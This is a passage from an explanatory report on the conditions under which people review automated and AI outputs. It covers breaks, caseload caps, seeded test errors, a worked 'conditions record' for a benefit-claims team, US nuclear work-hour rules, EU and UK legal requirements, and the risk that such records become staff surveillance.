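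Automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, so a shorter schedule does not necessarily mean less testing. But these tests mainly speed up the search for dangers people already know to look for. If the account of GPT-4 is right, people also need time to explore a model and find out what to test.

Competition adds to the pressure. In the same month, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

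In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. People who resign in protest know how their companies work, but may not be typical of the staff. Their departures are good evidence of serious disagreement about safety, but they don't show that a deadline caused testers to miss a particular danger.

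Repeated success under pressure can make a warning sign seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven crew. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but because the shuttles had returned safely, NASA and its contractor came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that most of those involved were following accepted procedures rather than knowingly breaking rules. The shuttle's 24 previous safe flights were compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. By the same calculation, an AI company that had released ten models without serious harm after shortened testing could not rule out a 26% chance of serious harm from the next one.

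## Measures that protect the quality of review

An employer whose reviewers miss errors can give them more rest, fewer cases, better-designed tasks or more power to object. Each measure addresses a particular cause, so a break does little for someone who is rushing to meet a target. Researchers have tested breaks and deliberately planted errors on professionals, but have done much less testing of caseload caps or the right to stop a process.

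### Breaks and rotation

Under European rules, staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. Keeping two screens in use therefore takes three people. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, officers at a checkpoint can switch to another position in between, but this is harder when they screen images remotely.

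*Why stop after 20 minutes?* tested whether screeners need a break every 20 minutes. One group screened simulated baggage for an hour with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, while another worked for an hour without stopping. Neither group's performance fell, but those who took breaks reported less distress. Sterchi (2023) describes the field test that followed in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?*. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* concludes from that test that screening for 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration wanes. However, officers may not notice when they need to stop, because people who are short of sleep judge their own alertness poorly. A fixed maximum with freedom to stop sooner would be safer than either measure alone.

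These results don't justify having an operator watch a live process for an hour at a stretch, because a signal may disappear before a distracted person looks back. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes the evidence on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ. It also cites research in which fatigue and the risk of incidents followed different trends over working hours, so an employer who asks only how tired people feel may choose the wrong schedule.

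Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This could preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode, and would show the employer how well people perform without the system. The proposal is from a list of remedies based on earlier research, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies together.

### Caps on cases

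A caseload cap needs a rule for the cases above it. Otherwise they pile up, and a manager may be tempted to raise the cap or release some cases without review. The employer can avoid this by setting the software to slow down as the queue grows and pause when the reviewer reaches the cap. Air traffic managers similarly hold aircraft on the ground when controllers along the route cannot safely handle more. Where cases cannot wait, as with emergency calls, the employer needs reserve staff instead.

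US federal rules have long limited people who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, or about one every five minutes in an eight-hour day. The laboratory must also set a limit for each person and reassess it at least every six months, and it may not use the legal maximum as a target.

Automation made this cap harder to set. Some laboratories use machines that direct the reader to the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. Regulators let them count a slide as half a slide if the reader looked only at those parts, which raised the maximum to 200 slides a day. In a small study published in 2010, Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when readers using such a machine examined more than 100 slides a day. A cap based on how much work automation is supposed to save may therefore be too high.

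### Fewer requests, sorted by stakes

Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an AI agent may do without approval, and saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The actions most likely to go wrong are not necessarily the best ones to review. Suppose each check costs €2 of a person's time and catches half of all errors.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Average loss a check prevents |
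|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a draft file | 5% | €1 | €0.03 |
| Email a customer | 1% | €200 | €1 |
| Pay a new supplier | 0.2% | €10,000 | €10 |

Only the payment is worth checking, although it is the least likely to be wrong. If the company could reverse a mistaken payment at a cost of €100, a check would prevent an average loss of only €0.10, so the payment could go through unchecked.

OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator used a similar scheme. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. For less serious actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. The user then makes one substantial decision instead of many small approvals, but this suits only changes that someone can undo.

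The evidence for sorting actions by risk is mostly indirect. For example, doctors accepted alerts more readily after a hospital cut the number of alerts by 75%. The main weakness of sorting is that a dangerous action wrongly classed as routine never reaches a reviewer. Someone therefore needs to check a random sample of the actions that went through without approval.

Reviewers also need guidance on which outputs to check most closely. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades.

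### Making review less repetitive

A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. As part of their job, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and commented on at least five a week. There were 2,493 interactions, so they skipped most. After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

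In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with colleagues, send messages to students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' criticisms, telling it to explain context more briefly and give away less in its hints.

The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing feature, and all but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before. They still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant had changed only once. They also disagreed about what it should do. One tutor realised that he had judged the same behaviour to be a fault in one conversation and good in another. Better software could reveal such disagreements, but the teaching team still had to decide what counted as an error.

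The study had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It measured how the tutors experienced the work but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The changes made reviewing more bearable in some respects but may not have made it more accurate.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may interpret the evidence to fit it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to AI recommendations when they saw them first. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first is meant to prevent this, and it limited deference to poor advice in the alien puzzles.

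Asking reviewers to give their own answer before seeing the system's did not help in a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI system's answer before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

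The researchers told all participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which was another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there is also the rate at which participants detected its errors. That rate was 52% for people who judged before seeing the system's answer and 65% for those who saw the answer first. The initial answers of the people who judged first had not become significantly less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants reported the system's decline unprompted,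 and 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

The effect of judging first in the last block could plausibly range from a 27-point loss to a 2-point gain, based on the reported averages and spreads. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but fairly good evidence that it gave no large benefit under these conditions. Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, but tiredness probably doesn't explain the result because unaided accuracy held up. However, it is unusual for a system to suddenly get every case wrong, and participants had no patient to examine.

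Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the system's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Recording doctors' first judgements could still help a hospital detect a fault that individual doctors miss. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Their first answers will match the system's in 70% of cases. If the system starts getting every case wrong, agreement will fall to 25%. A hospital that compares answers across all its doctors could notice this drop even if each doctor blames their own hearing for the disagreements.

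### Seeded test cases

Airports use Threat Image Projection (TIP) to test baggage screeners during ordinary work. The software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, explains that screeners get a message when they find the projected threat, when they fail to report it in time, and when they report a threat but TIP has not added one.

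Threat image projection (TIP) inserts images of fake threats into X-ray scans of bags, so screeners see threats more often. It also gives them feedback and measures their detection rate. Under EU rules, many airports take screeners off X-ray work if they score too low, until they have retrained and passed a test.

A high score on test images shows that screeners can find real threats only if the images are realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport. They judged that 34% contained visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag. Screeners at the airport detected the threat in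 88% of TIP images on average, but they may detect a smaller share of real weapons, which are less likely to be in plain view.

Seeded errors can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 test displays containing a T to 250 ordinary ones increased the share of real targets they found, without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every test display contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other.

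In a version where 80% of the test displays contained one letter and 20% the other, the overall detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking suggested that the rate rose because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in the tests, not because they examined more of each display. An insurer that plants only incorrect billing codes as test errors may therefore train its reviewers to find billing errors while they continue to miss cases where medical evidence was overlooked.

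The first experiment also used far more test cases than most workplaces could. The added displays raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with a system that makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, an employer would have to add 320 test cases. A few test cases can still reveal that reviewers have stopped checking, but may do little to keep them alert. The employer must also stop missed test cases from taking effect, for example by blocking a planted payment from leaving the bank.

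### A second reviewer

Adding a reviewer helps less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with a 90% chance that a reviewer catches each one, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. On average, one reviewer would catch 60% of all errors, and two working independently would catch 75%. If every error had the same 60% chance of being caught, two reviewers would catch 84%.

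People may also try less hard when they share a check. In 2018, Dietlind Cymek reported that people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who worked alone. In a 2023 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half believed that a robot had already checked the boards. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. Its partners found 3.3 of them on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent similar time and looked over similar areas, so the robot's partners seem to have looked at the defects without paying enough attention to notice them.

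Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. An employer can make the second check more useful by hiding the first reviewer's decision, as the EDPS suggests, or by having each reviewer look for different kinds of error. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person overseeing an output should not benefit from its approval. This would make little difference if two reviewers were only tired, but it would help where both would otherwise gain from approving the output.

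### Authority to stop before explaining

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader without first writing a justification, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. Letting reviewers object without first writing a justification would remove the extra work that makes objecting harder than approving.

Permission to stop does not ensure that people use it. Airlines commonly require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not stable by a set height, and many promise not to punish them for doing so. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots protected by such a promise have little reason to fear having to justify the decision in writing, but they may still see little risk in continuing or want to avoid the disruption.

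Reviewers also need the authority to change the result. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Letting the group object without giving reasons would therefore not have changed the outcome.

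### Repair human approval or replace it?

Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping people involved and improving the conditions they work under. They point out that breaks, rotation, seeded errors and audits do not depend on a person's judgement at the moment of review, so these measures can keep working after that judgement has weakened. They disagree with critics who expect better explanations to solve the problem, arguing that explanations can also mislead people and cannot relieve fatigue from a long session.

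Better working conditions are worthwhile only if they help reviewers catch enough errors to justify the cost, including errors that automated checks would miss. The mammogram readers in England show that people can do careful, repetitive work for long periods. But time and rest were not enough in the heart-sound trial, where most participants failed to notice that the system was deteriorating even though they could replay each recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway through.

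Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, favours relying less on routine approval by clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers to test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Systems that work without constant supervision could bring care to places with too few doctors. In an interview with Michigan Law, he also calls for monitoring how well people and AI perform together over time, since the best-resourced hospitals can put the most effort into designing how the two work together.

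Human review can also make a good system worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, warns that physician supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the system was right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right 81% of the time. Anthropic's automated check also stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. These results support automating routine checks and keeping people for rare, important decisions.

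That arrangement works only if the automated check does not fail on the same cases as the system and audits find new faults soon enough. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, a new fault makes 1% of them wrong, and experts audit a random 2%. Even if the experts recognise every faulty decision they see, they will find one only every five days on average, and by then the system will have made about 50 faulty decisions. That many errors may be acceptable for parking permits but not for cancer treatment. A fault that made every decision wrong would show up in the first day's audit. The people who handle only the weighty decisions would also need regular practice, because they would no longer get it from routine cases.

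In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the protection these policies expect. The policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift blame to frontline staff. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly warns that adding a person should not serve "to deflect accountability for the system's decisions".

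Green's approach depends on institutions that can judge the evidence and are willing to refuse a system. Refusal must also leave people better off, which is not certain if the alternative is slow or prejudiced human decision-making. Approval before use does not guarantee that a system will keep working well, because one that passes every test may perform worse afterwards.

The three positions lead to different responses to Cigna's denials. Repairing review would mean giving doctors the patient's file and enough time to read it. At five minutes a case, reviewing one director's monthly denials would take more than 30 full-time doctors. Replacing the signature with another automated check would cost less, but a check that used only the billing codes would still miss reasons to pay in the file. Under Green's approach, Cigna would have to show that its process was sound before using it, and could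 not offer a doctor's signature as proof.

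## What a record of oversight conditions should contain

If a doctor's signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a claim, an organisation that relies on the signature needs better evidence. Most organisations keep a log of who approved what, and when. An entry might show that a reviewer approved a benefit claim at 14:32, but it would look the same whether the reviewer had spent 20 minutes on the file with nothing else waiting or four seconds on it at the end of an 11-hour shift with 300 claims in the queue.

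If a log shows that a reviewer approved 50 claims in one minute, the reviewer clearly didn't study each one just before approving it. They may have read the files earlier and approved them together, or skipped them to meet a target. The log doesn't record the target, the vacancy that doubled the reviewer's caseload or the email in which the team asked for help. Without these details, someone reading the log can see who approved a mistake but can't tell whether that person had a realistic chance of catching it.

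A conditions record is a governance record in which an organisation documents the circumstances of review, such as caseload, available time, staffing and targets. It covers the work and not the individual. Gaube and colleagues count available time and resources among the organisational factors that affect oversight, and their example of a radiology department includes the time allotted to reviewing AI outputs. A conditions record would also show how much time the radiologists actually had each week.

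### What to write down

The record should start with the number of cases received, including any that nobody reviewed, and the total hours reviewers had for review after meetings, training and breaks. Dividing the hours by the cases gives the time available per case. To judge whether that is enough, the organisation also needs to know how much time a case needs.

An organisation can find the minimum time reviewers need per case by planting test cases with known errors during ordinary shifts, varying the caseload at random and measuring the detection rate at each pace. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors when they have 4 minutes per case, 82% with 6 minutes, 91% with 8 and 92% with 10. If the organisation's standard is 90%, its tested minimum is 8 minutes. This is an average for the usual mix of cases, so reviewers can clear an easy case in 2 minutes and spend 20 on a hard one.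 The organisation needs to repeat the test when the mix of cases or the software changes.

The record should include shift lengths and vacancies to show how the team's total hours were divided among reviewers. Six people working 30 hours each and four people working 45 both provide 180 reviewer-hours, but the four are likely to be more tired. If a manager waives a limit on working hours, the record should give the manager's name and reason.

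The record should also name who set each target and deadline. At Uber, managers decided to put one operator in each test car instead of two, and a log of the operator's actions would not have shown that decision. When normal rules lapse in an emergency, for example when a manager allows batch approvals to clear a backlog, the record should show who declared the emergency and when it began and ended. For operators watching a live system, the record should include the number of alarms instead of the number of cases. The process industry's alarm benchmarks show what a tested limit might look like.

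Records of overrides and escalations are informative only if they include what happened afterwards. If senior staff reverse most overrides, reviewers may be objecting too readily, or the organisation may be denying them the authority it promised. Someone needs to examine a sample of those cases to find out which.

The record should include requests for more time or staff, with the date, the answer and the reason for the answer. These entries show whether the people who controlled the budget knew about a problem before it caused harm. A request that nobody answered should stay in the record, marked as unanswered.

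### One team's week

Suppose a team checks an automated system's decisions on benefit claims. Its record for one week might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases received | 2,400, including 40 seeded errors |
| Cases left unreviewed | None |
| Reviewer-hours | 180 (five people, 36 hours each) |
| Time available per case | 4.5 minutes |
| Tested minimum | 8 minutes |
| Shifts and waivers | Longest shift 9 hours; no waivers |
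| Vacancies | One of six posts, empty for nine weeks |
| Target in force | Decide every claim within two days; set by the head of operations |
| Emergency modes | None |
| Overrides of real cases | 110; senior staff upheld 88 and reversed 22 |
| Escalations | 12 questions to senior staff; 4 answers came after the two-day deadline |
| Seeded errors caught | 30 of 40 |
| Requests | Team asked for two extra reviewers on Monday; head of operations refused on Thursday, citing the budget |

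The team had 180 × 60 ÷ 2,400 = 4.5 minutes per case. At the tested minimum of 8 minutes, it could have checked 1,350 cases. Checking all 2,400 would have taken 320 hours, the work of nearly nine people. Filling the vacancy would have raised the time available to 5.4 minutes. Hiring the two extra reviewers as well would have raised it to 7.2, still below the minimum, so the request that the head of operations refused was too small.

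The team caught 30 of 40 seeded errors, a detection rate of 75%. With only 40 test cases, luck could have moved that figure a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the plausible range. With p as the detection rate, n as the number of test cases and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The result is a range of about 60% to 86%. All of it is below the 90% standard, so one week of testing is enough to show that the team fell short, but not by how much. If the team caught 75% of 160 test cases over four weeks, the range would narrow to between 68% and 81%.

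Scores for individual reviewers would be far less reliable than the team's score. If a reviewer caught six of eight seeded errors, the range for their detection rate would be 41% to 93%, too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. This is a reason to report the result for the team, apart from any concern about monitoring staff.

The record also gives a rough count of the errors that got through. If the 88 upheld overrides were all real errors and the team caught 75% of such errors, the system made about 117 errors and the team missed about 29. Across the interval, the number missed could range from 15 to 59. This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

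Lack of time is a good explanation for the misses. In the earlier test, reviewers caught 70% of errors with 4 minutes and 82% with 6, which suggests about 73% with 4.5 minutes. The team caught 75%, which is close enough that carelessness isn't needed to explain the misses. The organisation could test this explanation by limiting the team to 1,350 cases a week for a month and checking whether detection rises to about 90%.

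### Why agreement rates mislead

Many organisations track how often reviewers agree with the system, because software can count this automatically. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the detection rate and f the share of correct outputs to which the reviewer objects. Then

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − h)

Suppose the system is right in 95% of cases and the reviewers never object to a correct output.

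| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 50 in 1,000 outputs | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 95% |
| Catches half the errors | 25 | 97.5% |
| Never looks | 0 | 100% |

A manager who treated high agreement as a sign of quality would rank these reviewers in reverse order. Aiming for 95% agreement would not fix this, because needless objections can offset missed errors in the rate. The benefit claims team overrode 110 of its 2,360 real cases, an agreement rate of 95.3%. A perfect team would have scored almost the same, but this team missed about 29 errors and objected to 22 correct decisions.

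Changes in the agreement rate over time are just as ambiguous. Reviewers' agreement with the system could rise from 95% to 97.5% because the system now makes half as many errors, or because reviewers now catch half as many. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the organisation knows how many there are.

### Work-hour records at US nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have kept records of working conditions for years, under rules that the NRC revised in 2008 to control fatigue. The rules, in Subpart I of Part 26 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover people such as reactor operators, maintenance workers and security guards. The online code (eCFR), in *§ 26.205 Work hours*, limits a person to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. It normally requires 10 hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in every nine days. Plants must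 also either provide a minimum number of days off or keep average hours to 54 a week.

Under these limits, the board operator at Texas City would have needed a waiver for the seventh of his 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts, which brought his week to 84 hours. Three weeks before the explosion, BP would have had to write down a reason for exceeding the limit.

According to eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions*, a nuclear plant can waive a worker's work-hour limits only if a designated manager decides that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to maintain security. A staff shortage alone is not enough. A trained supervisor must also assess the worker, normally face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor considers the worker's hours over at least the past 14 days, the time of day and whether tiredness could affect important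 tasks. The plant must document the circumstances, the work and period covered, and the grounds for both the manager's and the supervisor's judgements.

As far as practicable, waivers are only for circumstances that the plant could not reasonably have controlled. In an example from the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* involving two security officers, the plant should send Officer A home once Officer B's presence makes staffing sufficient, because there is no longer a reason for a waiver.

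eCFR's *§ 26.203 General provisions* requires plants to keep records of schedules, hours actually worked, waivers and fatigue assessments for at least three years, or until any related legal proceedings end. Comparing the schedules with the hours worked can reveal a staffing problem that neither record would show alone.

Each year, plants report to the NRC how many times they waived each work-hour limit, with separate counts for different jobs and for planned or unplanned shutdowns. They also report how many workers received one waiver, how many received two, and so on. Ten waivers spread across ten people suggest occasional disruption, while ten for one person may mean the plant cannot fill a post. Plants must review these records annually to judge whether they have enough staff, which makes excess hours a concern for management as well as for the tired worker.

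Plants granted 3,800 waivers in 2010 and 338 in 2015, a fall of 91%, according to NRC figures reported in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (Lochbaum, 2017), a blog post published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. 2010 is the first year the post gives under the revised rules. The plant with the most waivers in 2015 had 69, of which 54 related to a single security exercise.

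Better scheduling probably explains part of the fall. But in 2011 the NRC also let plants average hours instead of counting days off, so some schedules that had needed a waiver may have stopped needing one. The figures measure compliance with limits on hours, not how alert people were or how many faults they caught.

In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed abolishing the annual reports as an unnecessary burden, citing the decline in waivers as evidence that the limits work. Plants would still keep the records for inspectors. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

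The NRC's case is reasonable on cost, since few waivers remain to report. But the annual reports showed the decline across the whole industry. Without them, an inspector could still find a rise at one plant by asking for its files, but could more easily miss a slow rise at many plants. A company with several review teams faces a similar choice. It could keep the detailed records locally and send a short summary to someone outside the teams' management.

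A company that reviews AI outputs could copy the rules on waivers almost unchanged, requiring a named manager to justify in advance any week below the tested minimum. It would also need to record caseloads and seeded errors, because a well-rested reviewer may still have only 4.5 minutes for a case that needs 8.

### What EU and UK law requires

The EU's AI Act requires records of what a high-risk system does, but not of the conditions in which people oversee it. Under Article 12, these systems must log events automatically so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Other laws may require logs to be kept longer, but six months can be too short for a dispute.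 In the Cigna case, for example, the outside review came seven months after van Terheyden's blood test.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A court could read "support" as including enough time, but the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum review time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Mitchell and colleagues find the same gap in governance frameworks more widely, which list the tasks overseers must be able to perform but rarely address whether overseers can realistically perform them.

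The most detailed logging rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The rules do not require it to record how many other matches the verifiers checked that day or whether anyone told them to hurry.

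Public bodies and some companies must also describe their oversight arrangements in an impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment can include a plan to give reviewers eight minutes per case, but the Act does not require a weekly record of whether they got that time.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. Organisations therefore have time to establish their own tested minimums before then.

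In the UK, an organisation's duties depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft the regulator published for consultation on 31 March, covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Organisations must provide safeguards for these decisions, including ways for people to contest them and obtain human intervention. The draft reflects changes to the law that took effect on 5 February 2026.

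According to an article from the legal publisher Chambers, meaningful human involvement in AI recruitment must be active and genuine, and the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A log can show that someone acted before the decision took effect, but other evidence is needed to show that their involvement was genuine, such as how much time they had and which errors they caught. The benefit claims team had the authority to change decisions but had little more than half the time it needed.

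A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final guidance in summer 2026, and the new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September.

As a cautious default, the EDPS proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A conditions record would help an organisation recognise when this applies. If reviewers approve nearly everything and catch few seeded errors, the system is in effect deciding, even though a person signs each case.

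### How people can game the record

Once managers judge teams by their records, teams have a reason to improve the entries instead of the reviews. Minimum review times are especially easy to game. If an organisation locks the approve button until a case has been open for eight minutes, a reviewer can open the case, answer emails and approve it when the button unlocks. The log will look the same as if the reviewer had spent that time on the case.

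Reviewers who are short of time may also open several cases at once. The conditions record can reveal this because it counts working hours separately. If the log showed eight minutes on each of the 2,400 claims, the total would be 320 hours of review in a week when the team worked 180. A team with enough hours could wait for the timer to run out on each case without creating such a discrepancy, and only its missed seeded errors would reveal the problem. The tested minimum is safer as a limit on how many cases managers assign than as a rule for how long reviewers keep each case open.

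Managers can change the figures by changing definitions. Counting 20 hours of meetings as review time would raise the benefit claims team's average from 4.5 to 5 minutes per case without giving anyone more time to read. The nuclear rules prevent a similar manipulation by counting breaks as working hours unless the worker has a real opportunity to sleep. For a review team, breaks should count towards the length of the shift but not towards the time available for cases.

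Exceptions to limits on working hours can also hide overwork. Nuclear plants do not have to follow the limits during a declared emergency, which is sensible when sending an operator home could be dangerous. But a company could avoid recording breaches of its own limits by declaring an emergency whenever its queue grew. This would be harder if emergency hours counted towards the weekly total and someone outside the team reviewed repeated declarations.

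Seeded errors lose their value if reviewers learn to recognise them or managers choose easy ones. Someone who is not responsible for the team's results should select the errors and replace them regularly. The same person should approve any change to the tested minimum, and only after a new test. Otherwise a manager whose team falls short of the minimum could lower it from 8 minutes to 4 so that the team meets it.

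Records written after something has gone wrong are even less reliable. A manager may sincerely remember that staffing was adequate, while a reviewer may just as sincerely remember more pressure than there was. Software can reduce much of this reliance on memory by copying case counts, queue lengths and rosters into the record at the end of each day. People then need to add only what software cannot capture, such as the reason for a waiver or a refusal, and they should add it when they make the decision. The nuclear rules require the supervisor's assessment before the extra work starts, but § 26.207 sets no deadline for recording the grounds, so a plant could still write them later.

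When someone corrects an honest mistake, the organisation should keep the original entry and add the correction beside it, with the date, the reason and the name of the person making it. An auditor can then compare a sample of entries with payroll totals and the original emails requesting staff. A late entry may still be useful, for example as a record of a telephone request, provided it is marked as late.

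## Keeping the record from becoming surveillance of staff

Payroll totals and time stamps make a conditions record hard to falsify, but a manager could also use them to see which reviewer is slowest. If the manager then uses them to decide who gets a bonus, that is function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Reviewers who expect this have reason to avoid difficult cases or stop reporting that they are short of time, which would make the record less accurate.

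### How a safety record turns into monitoring

In the 1990s, the American scholar Philip Agre described how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. He called this capture and divided it into five phases. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, apply the idea to records that organisations keep in order to answer for their algorithms. The benefit claims team from the earlier example could go through the phases like this:

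| Phase | What it involves | In the benefit claims team |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Dividing an activity into basic units | A manager divides review into opening a file, reading it, deciding and giving reasons |
| Articulation | Setting rules for how the units fit together | Every case must go through these steps in order |
| Imposition | Getting people to work that way | Reviewers must log each step |
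| Instrumentation | Collecting data on the rearranged work | Software attaches a time and a reviewer's name to each step |
| Elaboration | Storing, analysing and merging the data | An analyst adds payroll data and ranks reviewers by cases per paid hour |

Once the software attaches names to the record, the manager can rank staff with a single query, even if nobody planned to at the start. If the manager had chosen the week's queue as the basic unit, the record would not contain the data needed to rank individuals.

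People also change their behaviour to suit the tracking. Chappidi and colleagues describe "coffee badging", in which employees whose company counts office visits tap their card at the door and soon leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. Similarly, a reviewer may leave a file open until a timer runs out, and the employer may respond by tracking mouse movements.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 47% said their organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 reported that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent described people who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Only 18% were concerned about data re-use.

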